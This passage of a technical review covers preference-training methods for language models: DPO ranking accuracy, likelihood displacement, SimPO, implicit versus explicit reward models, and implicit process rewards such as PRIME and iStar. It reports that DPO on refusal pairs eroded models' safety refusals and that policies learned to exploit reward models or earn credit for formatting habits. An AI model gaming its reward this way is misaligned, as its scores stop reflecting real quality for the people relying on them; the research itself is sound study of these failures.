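| 50 | $5 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.007 |

Long responses can easily produce the larger gaps. If two 200-token responses differ by 0.25 in average log-probability per token, the gap is 50. The loss can therefore fall a lot while many pairs stay in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues used DPO to train three models with up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's public preference data. For one of them, Pythia 2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly by the time the loss on held-out pairs reached its minimum.

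Published models did no better. Most of the preference-trained models in the study had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. On one dataset, AlpacaFarm, four well-known 7-billion-parameter models scored 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% after dividing each log-likelihood by length. (Preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total log-likelihood and partly explains the scores below 50%.)

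The objective itself is only a small part of the problem, and real training stops far short of its optimum. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer one response, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of that response over the other by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. With 80% agreement and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about a million, enough to correct a misranking when the reference model's log-probability gap is below 13.9. Chen and colleagues calculated that perfectly optimized versions of the four models would have ranked 93% to 99% of the AlpacaFarm pairs correctly, taking the median over a range of $\beta$.

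Chen and colleagues stress that ranking accuracy doesn't measure the quality of the policy's own responses, because the responses in a dataset often come from other models and the policy may never write anything like them. In their run with Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's own responses rose together at first. Once the weights had moved far enough from the starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still improving at that stage, so tracking it would not have revealed the drop in win rate.

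### How both responses lose probability

DPO often lowers the probability of preferred responses as well as rejected ones. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Suppose the log-likelihood of a preferred response goes from −100 to −110, while that of the rejected response goes from −105 to −135. The gap widens from 5 to 25, so the loss falls, but the preferred response becomes about 22,000 times less likely.

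Rafailov and colleagues offer a reason to expect the fall, based on an identity in *From r to Q*. For responses sampled from the reference model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The average reward on the reference model's own text can only fall from its starting value, because the KL divergence is zero when training begins and positive as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. In the Australian example, good training improves the policy by swapping the probabilities of Sydney and Canberra, but the average log-ratio under the reference model falls from zero to 0.6 × (−0.69) + 0.3 × 0.69 ≈ −0.21.

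The identity alone does not determine how the average log-ratio of preferred responses changes. But developers commonly fine-tune the model on those responses first and use the result as the reference model. The preferred responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so their average log-ratio should fall too. Rafailov and colleagues observed this decline in their Reddit summarization runs. When they skipped the fine-tuning stage, the average reward showed little trend, and the reward for preferred responses stayed above zero.

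That can't be the whole explanation, since later experiments found similar falls in models that had skipped this stage. The identity also doesn't determine where the lost probability goes, except that it must go to text outside the pair, which nobody has compared with other text. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the likelihoods of both responses also drop sharply on test data, so the effect is not limited to the training pairs.

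### When the probability goes to the wrong answer

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement". It is harmless if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good, such as the same answer in other words. They call it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse responses, including ones with the opposite meaning.

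To find the cause, the researchers used a simpler setting in which each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed, and each answer was one token. They fine-tuned a model on the preferred answers to such prompts, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected answer. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

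| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | No (with a space before it), Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | No (with a space before it), Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Sure (with a space before it), No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Yes (with a space before it) |

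Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely. When the two answers had opposite meanings, as in the last row, the displaced probability went mostly to variants of the preferred answer.

This happens because of how a network computes its logits. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden vector or hidden representation. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the token's logit is the inner product of its vector and the hidden vector. The inner product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way. To widen the gap between the logits of "No" and "Never", training moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common.

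In an invented example, each token is represented by two numbers, the first measuring negation and the second emphasis. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (0, −1), and training moves the hidden vector four units in that direction.

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.53 | −0.46 |
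| Never | (1, 1) | −4 | 0.05 | 0.0006 | −4.46 |
| Yes | (−1, −0.5) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.46 | +1.54 |

"No" and "Never" are equally negative, so the update contains no information about negation. It only favors less emphatic words, including "Yes". Afterwards, "No" scores four points above "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has the highest reward of the three. Displacement therefore damages the implicit reward model as well as the policy, and checking only the training pairs wouldn't reveal the damage.

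For longer responses, the analysis by Razin and colleagues leads to a measure of how similar a model finds the two responses in a pair. Let $\mathbf{H}^+$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $\mathbf{H}^-$ the same for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\langle \mathbf{H}^+, \mathbf{H}^- \rangle - \|\mathbf{H}^+\|^2$$

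The researchers split two public preference datasets into subsets by score and trained models on each. Training on higher-scoring subsets caused larger drops in the probability of the preferred responses, while training on the lowest-scoring subsets raised it. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the responses and the similarity of their last hidden vectors, did not predict the drops. Length probably contributes to the score's success, since high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, which adds positive terms to the first part of the formula.

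The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues gave Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct unsafe requests, sampled two responses to each, and always marked a refusal as preferred over a compliant response. The models already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs, and a separate reward model chose between them. DPO on this data reduced Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

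Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding a term to the loss that directly raises the likelihood of preferred responses also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Filtering worked with up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more. Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a serious drawback, though a model may learn little from pairs of near-identical refusals. DPO improves chat models in many other studies, and Razin and colleagues conclude that displacement is often harmless in that setting. All the models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

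### SimPO: using likelihood as the reward

If log-ratios and probabilities disagree, one remedy is to train on the probabilities directly. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that nearly half of the training pairs that a DPO model's reward ranked correctly were in the wrong order by average log-likelihood. Their method, simple preference optimization, drops the reference model and uses the average log-likelihood as the reward:

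$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and the margin $\gamma$ sets the minimum difference the loss requires between the two rewards. For example, with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the preferred response's average log-probability must be 0.5 higher than the rejected response's for the modeled preference probability to reach 50%.

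Average log-likelihood worked badly when researchers used it as an unsupervised reward, because a policy could raise it by repeating itself. SimPO also uses average log-likelihood, but preference labels determine which response should have the higher average, and the policy trains on a fixed set of responses rather than on responses it generates.

The table compares DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Only the AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for length. Before preference training, the "base" models had only one round of fine-tuning on public data, while the "instruct" models were already finished chat models.

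| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

SimPO beat DPO in every comparison and needed about 20% less time and 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation. Dividing the log-likelihood by response length is essential to SimPO. Without this step, the AlpacaEval 2 score of the Mistral base model fell from 21.5 to 11.9, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Summed log-likelihood favors short responses, so when the preferred response is the longer one, training has to counteract that bias by making long text more probable in general. On held-out responses, the correlation between average log-likelihood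 and length was 0.82 without the division, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

SimPO reduces the mismatch between reward and generation but doesn't remove it. Models sample responses according to their total probability, and Chen and colleagues point out that there is no known way to sample according to the average log-probability per token. For example, a 10-token response with an average log-probability of −0.5 has a total of −5, and a 100-token response with an average of −0.4 has a total of −40. SimPO's reward is higher for the second response, even though the model is about $10^{15}$ times less likely to generate it word for word.

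The loss still depends on the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' log-likelihoods, so both can fall. Meng and colleagues found that a larger margin lowered the average log-likelihood of preferred responses. As the margin increased, the reward ranked a steadily larger share of held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate rose and then declined. Beyond some point, better ranking went with worse responses, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

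Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, give a derivation that the original method lacked. If the training objective has an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty, the DPO algebra gives a reward of $\alpha \log \pi(y \mid x)$ plus a constant that cancels, as in DPO. This reward doesn't use a reference model. Dividing by length and adding a margin are practical changes that don't follow from the derivation.

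They then tested the entropy objective in reinforcement learning, where the policy writes new responses during training and an explicit reward model scores them. At a learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, all three Pythia models they tried learned to exploit the reward model. At a tenth of that rate, the 1-billion-parameter model improved on its starting point, but it did about as well without the entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point. They ran each setting only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

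These experiments test the objective behind SimPO, which includes an entropy bonus that rewards the policy for improbable text. They do not test SimPO's own reward, but they suggest that the theory does not explain SimPO's stability. Çağatan and Akgün point to the fixed dataset and the margin, while Meng and colleagues credit a small learning rate and varied data. *SimPER*, a successor, removes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and uses the inverse perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average log-likelihood.

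### Implicit and explicit models as judges

Leaving generation aside, one can use the log-ratio purely as a judge of finished responses. Several studies found that implicit reward models do this worse than explicit ones, especially on data unlike their training set. This is puzzling because the two are so alike. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. They differ only in the score. The implicit model uses the scaled log-ratio, while the explicit model combines the hidden vector for the whole response, $\mathbf{h}_{x,y}$, with a learned vector $\mathbf{u}$:

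$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = \langle \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{h}_{x,y} \rangle$$

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) refutes one proposed explanation, that the implicit model misranks responses because it has a harder task. The argument was that the model's score comes from a policy, so training it to prefer correct answers also trains it to write them, and for many problems writing a solution is much harder than checking one.

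A model's implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one even if the model almost never generates a correct response, because the reward depends on the ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's. If we multiply the reference model's probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, every correct response scores exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. But the total probability of a correct response grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, the new model solves it at most once in about 45 million.

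This proves that such a model exists but leaves open whether training will find it. The researchers therefore trained Pythia-1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Each prompt described a network, the preferred response was a valid cycle, and the rejected response was an invalid ordering of the same points. On new networks, the implicit model picked the valid cycle 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. When asked to generate cycles, the implicit model produced no correct ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

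Learning to judge responses therefore doesn't require learning to generate them, so the need to generate them can't explain why implicit reward models judge worse. This result is only about judging, so it doesn't show whether the difficulty of generation explains why policies trained with DPO sometimes write worse responses than those trained by reinforcement learning.

### How training spreads to new responses

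To find the real cause, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other response. They assumed that the hidden vectors stay fixed, so that training changes only $\mathbf{u}$ in the explicit model and the token vectors in the implicit one. For a small step, the change in the explicit model's score for a new response with hidden vector $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is proportional to

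$$\langle \bar{\mathbf{h}}, \mathbf{h}^+ \rangle - \langle \bar{\mathbf{h}}, \mathbf{h}^- \rangle$$

where $\mathbf{h}^+$ and $\mathbf{h}^-$ belong to the preferred and rejected responses. The score rises if the new response is closer to the preferred one than to the rejected one. Hidden vectors capture much of a text's meaning, so a paraphrase of a good answer should gain even if it shares no words with it.

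For the implicit model, the formula has an inner product for every pairing of a position in the new response with a position in a training response. Each inner product is multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the tokens at those two positions. If the tokens match, the coefficient is positive, and similarity works as it does in the explicit model. If they differ, the coefficient can be negative, and then similarity to the preferred response lowers the score. A negative coefficient is most likely when each token would have been a probable choice in the other's place. This is typically true of synonyms, so training that raises the reward of a preferred response can lower the reward of its paraphrase.

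As a simple example of the problem, suppose a model answers with one token and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.3, and "No" and "Never" 0.1 each. One training step then favors "Yes" over "No", changing only the vectors of those two tokens. The table gives the changes relative to the size of the step.

| Answer | In the training pair? | Change in logit | Change in log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
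| Yes | Preferred | +1 | +0.6 |
| No | Rejected | −1 | −1.4 |
| Sure | No | 0 | −0.4 |
| Never | No | 0 | −0.4 |

The probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" fall by the same factor, because the softmax rescales all the probabilities together. The implicit reward model has learned to rank "Yes" above "No", but not "Sure" above "Never".

Razin and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of training steps and prompts. If the hidden vectors are fixed and all responses are one token long, the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of tokens absent from training stays at exactly 50% (a tie counts as half). This is true even when the model ranks every training pair correctly, and however well the hidden vectors capture meaning. The proof also assumes that the learning rate is small enough and that both kinds of model can fit the training data.

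The explicit model has a better guarantee. After enough training, it correctly ranks every new pair that the widest-margin direction ranks correctly. This is the direction that separates preferred from rejected training responses by the widest margin. If the hidden vectors of "Yes" and "Sure" lie on one side and those of "No" and "Never" on the other, the explicit model ranks the new pair correctly. The guarantee does not apply if the vectors are badly arranged.

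Real training changes the hidden vectors, and real responses share many tokens, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to ordinary reward models. It predicts that implicit models should degrade more when the wording changes.

### Tests with new wording and new subjects

The first test used questions about whether a model agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that express agreement and four that express disagreement, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. They used four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained all the weights. Every reward model ranked the original responses perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy averaged about 2%.

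The implicit models' 2% accuracy is much worse than the 50% in the theorem. They almost always ranked disagreement higher when the wording was new. Negative coefficients can cause such a reversal, much as training on "No" over "Never" raised the reward of "Yes". However, the test was deliberately severe, with only eight training responses and little overlap in wording.

The second test was closer to normal use. The researchers trained reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using either UltraFeedback, a set of chat preferences, or RewardMATH, a set of right and wrong math solutions. The table shows the average percentage of pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly.

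| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | The same test set, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics test | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

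The fifth row has the clearest contrast. Explicit and implicit models were both nearly perfect on new examples from RewardMATH, but on mathematics from another benchmark the explicit models kept their accuracy while the implicit models fell almost to chance. High accuracy on held-out data from the same source is therefore weak evidence that an implicit model has learned to recognize correct mathematics. The researchers classify the second benchmark as a change of wording, but it also differs in its problems and in who or what wrote the solutions, so wording may not explain the whole drop.

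After training on chat, however, the implicit models were about 10 points better than the explicit ones on mathematics and code. The theory doesn't explain this, and Razin and colleagues leave the cause for future work. The last row is a tie only because neither kind did much better than guessing.

The researchers also tested two other possible causes of the gap. The implicit score depends on the hidden vectors at every position, and some from the middle of a sentence may be misleading, so they trained explicit models on all those intermediate vectors as well. They also trained implicit models without subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood. Neither change explained the gap. The second result suggests that methods without a reference model, such as SimPO, could have the same weakness when their scores are used to judge responses.

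Explicit reward models also separated the two responses in a pair more widely, relative to the overall spread of their scores, an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that reinforcement learning makes slow progress when the sampled responses all have similar rewards.

Not all rewards based on token probabilities have this weakness. Razin and colleagues also trained verifiers, which score a response by the probability of a "Yes" verdict, and found them similar to explicit reward models in their robustness to new wording. A verifier takes the response as part of its prompt, so the response affects the score mainly through the hidden vector, and training directly adjusts the probabilities of only the "Yes" and "No" tokens.

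## Learning step rewards from final outcomes

Outcome labels are much easier to collect than preference pairs, because a program can produce them. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained the log-ratio on these labels and then used it to score individual steps. They call the result an implicit process reward model.

### From outcome labels to step scores

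Math-Shepherd labels each step automatically by Monte Carlo sampling, much as *VinePPO* estimates value. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, this requires 80 extra responses per problem.

Yuan and colleagues avoid this sampling. They score a whole response $y$ with the same scaled log-ratio as DPO, $r(y)$, between a model $\pi_\phi$ and the reference model. They train $\pi_\phi$ so that $\sigma(r(y))$ predicts the outcome label $l$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The cross-entropy loss is

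$$-\,l \log \sigma(r(y)) - (1-l)\log\big(1 - \sigma(r(y))\big)$$

DPO can use a problem only if the data includes both a right and a wrong response to it. This loss doesn't need pairs, so it can also use problems with only one response.

The score of a partial response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens so far, times $\beta$. If $q_t$ is this partial sum after token $t$, the reward for a step is the change in $q$ between its start and its end. Yuan and colleagues prove that

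$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\Big]$$

This makes the partial sum a kind of average of the final scores over all the ways the reference model might finish the response. This follows because the probability ratio for a full response is the ratio for the part already written times the ratio for the rest. The ratio for the rest averages to 1 over the reference model's continuations, because the probabilities of $\pi_\phi$ add up to 1.

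The identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, so it can't show that the step scores are accurate. The average in it is of the model's own scores, not the true outcomes.

With a small $\beta$, the average is also close to the best case. Suppose right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, ignoring a constant that shifts all the scores. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues use, the partial sum is 0.77 if only 1% of continuations succeed and 0.97 if half of them do. The partial sum therefore depends mostly on whether success is still possible, and much less on how likely it is.

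The log-ratio of an already probable response is capped, and the same cap applies to a problem's right responses as a group. If the reference model solves the problem with probability $p$, the average score of its right responses can't exceed $\beta \ln(1/p)$. For $p = 0.45$ and $\beta = 0.05$ this is 0.04, which the sigmoid converts to a predicted success probability of only 51%. On fresh responses, the model therefore has to separate right from wrong mainly by giving the wrong ones low scores.

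### The comparison with Monte Carlo labels

Yuan and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained reward models starting from the same model. They tested each reward model by having it pick one of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. Three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters had written these solutions, and each solution received the score of its lowest-scoring step. A single sampled solution was correct 39.1% of the time on average.

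| Reward model | Average accuracy of the chosen solution |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's raw log-likelihood, no reward training | 45.8 |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on the same problems | 47.8 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy loss | 48.4 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy loss, equal numbers of right and wrong responses per problem | 49.0 |
| Implicit, DPO loss | 50.4 |

According to the abstract, the implicit model beat Math-Shepherd with less than 1/38 of the training data. The detailed comparison covers computation rather than data. Math-Shepherd needed 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version for collecting data and training, and performed slightly worse. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels in a second stage of training did not improve results further.

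Choosing by the raw likelihood of an ordinary chat model (first row) already gives more than half of the improvement over a single sample. The cross-entropy version's accuracy fell from 70.6% with 4 candidates from the 70-billion-parameter model to 67.2% with 64. Accuracy at picking finished solutions is also only indirect evidence about the step rewards, since a model can choose well without identifying where the other solutions went wrong.

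Reward training made the models better at judging solutions but worse at solving problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 45.2% to 28.6% with the cross-entropy loss and to 25.8% with DPO.

### PRIME: updating the reward model during training

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy learns to write text unlike the reward model's training data. Keeping a Monte Carlo process reward model up to date would require new step labels throughout the run. An implicit reward model needs only outcome labels, which reinforcement learning on checkable problems already produces. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the PRIME algorithm, which is built on this idea. The policy, the reward model and the reference model all start as copies of one fine-tuned model, so every token's reward is zero at first. Each iteration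 has five steps.

1. The policy writes four responses to each problem in a batch.
2. A program checks the answers, or runs the code against tests, and drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy.
3. The reward model and the reference model process the remaining responses, which gives a log-ratio for every token. The reward model then trains on the outcome labels with the cross-entropy loss.
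4. The algorithm combines the log-ratios and the outcome labels into an advantage for each token.
5. The policy updates its token probabilities with PPO's loss, which limits the size of each change. There is no KL penalty.

For token $t$ of response $i$, with $T_i$ tokens and no discounting of later rewards, the advantage is

$$A_t^i = \sum_{s=t}^{T_i}\big[r_\phi(y_s^i) - b_i\big] + \big[r_o(y^i) - c_i\big]$$

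Here $r_\phi(y_s^i)$ is the scaled log-ratio of one token and $r_o(y^i)$ is the outcome reward. The baseline $b_i$ is the average token reward of the other responses to the same problem, and $c_i$ is their average outcome reward. The second bracket is the same for every token in a response, as in GRPO, so only the sum distinguishes one token from another.

Cui and colleagues first briefly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions. They then added the implicit rewards to four reinforcement learning algorithms and trained the model with each for 240 steps. (REINFORCE weights all tokens by the outcome reward, and RLOO first subtracts the average reward of the other responses.) The table shows average scores on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 28.8.

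| Algorithm | Outcome labels only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

With RLOO, PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps. A longer run of 592 steps raised the average to 43.9. Runs that skipped the fine-tuning stage improved much faster but leveled off after about 50 steps, possibly because the responses became less varied.

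Reward models that were updated during the run got better at telling the policy's right responses from its wrong ones. A frozen model that had trained on 500,000 extra responses started out accurate but got steadily worse. Surprisingly, starting the reward model as a plain copy of the policy worked better than starting from the one with extra training. Cui and colleagues suggest that this is because the copy only ever trains on the current policy's responses. Some other choices made little difference, such as whether the reference model stayed fixed or followed the policy.

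One ablation helps separate the benefit of dividing the reward among tokens from the benefit of having a second score for the whole response. It uses the implicit model with REINFORCE in two ways. The first, which averaged 36.6, subtracts the sum of the log-ratios before each token from the outcome reward, as PPO does with the output of its value network. The second, which averaged 37.8, adds the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end, as PRIME does. Cui and colleagues conclude that implicit models work better as rewards than as values.

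But the log-ratios from a token to the end add up to the response's total minus the partial sum before the token. So the two advantages differ only by the total, which is the same for every token in a response, and both divide credit among the tokens in the same way. On these figures, dividing the credit accounts for 0.6 points of the gain over plain REINFORCE, and the reward model's score for the whole response accounts for the other 1.2. Differences this small could be chance, but the main results don't show that PRIME works because it finds the important tokens.

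### Agents that act over many turns

Monte Carlo sampling is harder for an agent that shops on a website or plays a game, because its actions change its surroundings and returning to an earlier state may be slow or impossible. Implicit rewards don't require rerunning the task from the middle, so Zhang considers them a good fit for agents.

iStar, from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, gives one reward to each turn, which consists of some reasoning and an action. The reward is the scaled log-ratio of the whole turn between the reward model and the latest saved copy of the policy. After each batch, the reward model trains with the DPO loss on pairs of successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same task. The advantage of a turn has two parts:

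$$A = A^{E} + \alpha A^{S}$$

$A^E$ compares the outcome of the whole attempt with the outcomes of other attempts. $A^S$ compares the turn's own reward with the rewards of all turns in the group and, unlike PRIME, doesn't include the rewards of later turns. (The two parts are attempt-level and turn-level, although Zhang's survey describes them as turn-level and token-level.) Liu and colleagues reward whole turns because they expect token rewards to be too noisy in long interactions.

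Tests of iStar with RLOO used two models with 7 billion parameters each. On WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description, iStar raised the success rate from 77.4% to 86.5%, compared with 81.5% for PRIME. The best competing method, GiGPO, which compares actions that different attempts took in the same state, reached 84.1%. The results of both iStar and GiGPO varied by about 3 to 4 points between runs, so it is uncertain which is better. On VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, iStar raised the success rate from 86.3% to 91.7%.

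### What the outcome label leaves open

The main objection to all these methods, which also applies to DPO's token scores, is that training constrains only the total score, while reinforcement learning uses the individual scores. Gao and colleagues argue that a formatting habit that accompanies success can then receive credit for it. Suppose that the right solutions in the training data begin with a heading, and the wrong ones have no heading and contain a false step. A reward model that rewards the heading could fit these labels as well as one that penalizes the false step.

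| Where the model puts the reward | Heading, sound step | No heading, false step | Heading, false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the step | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| On the heading | +2 | −2 | +2 |

Both models correctly score the first two responses, which are in the training data, and disagree only about the third. Selecting among solutions in the same style won't reveal the problem, but a policy trained on the second model's rewards will learn to write headings.

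Implicit models tend to rely on exact wording, which makes this kind of error more likely. The solutions that Gao and colleagues used for training have such a format, with steps tagged "ASSESS", "ADVANCE" or "VERIFY".

### Training every prefix to predict the outcome

Gao and colleagues propose to train the scores of partial responses directly. Their prefix-value model computes the average log-ratio over the first $t$ tokens:

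$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)}$$

The loss then trains the model to predict correctly at every position. In a response that ends with the right answer, the loss at position $t$ is $-\log \sigma(\bar v_t - m)$, and in one that ends with a wrong answer it is $-\log[1 - \sigma(\bar v_t + m)]$. The margin $m$ pushes the values of $\bar v_t$ for right and wrong responses further apart. In the main experiments, $\beta$ is 10 and $m$ is 5.

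Every prefix of a successful response gets a positive label, even if it contains a mistake that the policy later corrects. This makes sense if the score estimates value rather than correctness. Each response is one sample of what can happen after each of its prefixes, and over many responses the score should approach the chance of success. Because of the margin and the balanced training data, $\sigma(\bar v_t)$ is not an exact probability in practice.

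The new loss restricts how credit can be assigned more than the old one did. A closing phrase that accompanies success can no longer receive all the credit, because the prefixes before it must already predict the outcome. The heading can still receive credit, because it predicts success from the first line onward. If a heading and a sound solution always occur together, no loss on the same data can separate them.

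Training also targets the average log-ratio, whereas a token's credit is the change in the unaveraged sum, which is the token's own scaled log-ratio. The sum and the average can change in opposite directions. Suppose the log-ratios of the first 100 tokens average 0.05 and the next token's is 0.02. The token gets positive credit because the sum rises, even though the average falls slightly and lowers the predicted chance of success.

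A token that doesn't affect the outcome should get zero credit. But keeping the average at a constant positive level requires every token, including the irrelevant ones, to have the same positive log-ratio. Gao and colleagues describe their credit as a local signal and acknowledge that it is neither a change in probability nor an unbiased estimate of the long-term reward.

They tested that signal by cutting solutions at random points, trying the five most probable next tokens, and finishing the solution once from each. Across 2,500 continuations, the correlation between a token's credit and the final outcome was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero at this sample size. The accumulated score did better, ranking a successful continuation above an unsuccessful one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The outcome of a single continuation is very noisy, so even perfect token credit might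 correlate only weakly with it. Finishing the solution many times from each token would be a fairer test.

### Locating errors and choosing answers

The prefix-value model's clearest gains are in finding errors. The table compares it with the earlier implicit model, which trains only on totals, and with Q-RM, a reward model trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions. The two tests are the same as in the earlier comparison with the endogenous reward: locating the first wrong step (F1) and choosing among several solutions (accuracy). The first test uses ProcessBench, a benchmark whose solutions differ in format from the training data.

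| Base model | F1: implicit | F1: Q-RM | F1: prefix-value | Choice: implicit | Choice: Q-RM | Choice: prefix-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 27.3 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 37.7 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 19.7 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.3 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 47.3 | 46.8 |

(In the introduction to their paper, Gao and colleagues swap the choice scores of the implicit and DPO models for Qwen3-0.6B. These figures follow their results table.)

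F1 rises by almost 14 points on the smallest model but by 3.4 on the largest, where the choice of answers hardly changes. The benefit may therefore shrink with scale, although four models from two families are too few to establish a trend. The difference between the two tests fits the objection. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the total alone was enough to pick good answers in a familiar format, while the scores of individual steps had room to improve.

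The method used to read a step's score from the model matters almost as much as the training method. Yuan and colleagues judge a step by the sum of the log-ratios up to its end, while Gao and colleagues use only the log-ratios of the step's own tokens. On Qwen3-0.6B, the prefix-value model's F1 is 32.1 with the partial sum and 39.1 with the step's own tokens. This result is hard to reconcile with the argument that training should match use, because the partial sum is closer to what the model learned to predict.

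The position of the training signal matters too. Giving more weight to early prefixes raised F1 on the same model to 40.1, but lowered the accuracy of its choices on MATH-500 from 45.2% to 43.1%. Giving more weight to late prefixes lowered F1 to 37.2 and raised accuracy to 46.5%.

### Training policies on prefix values

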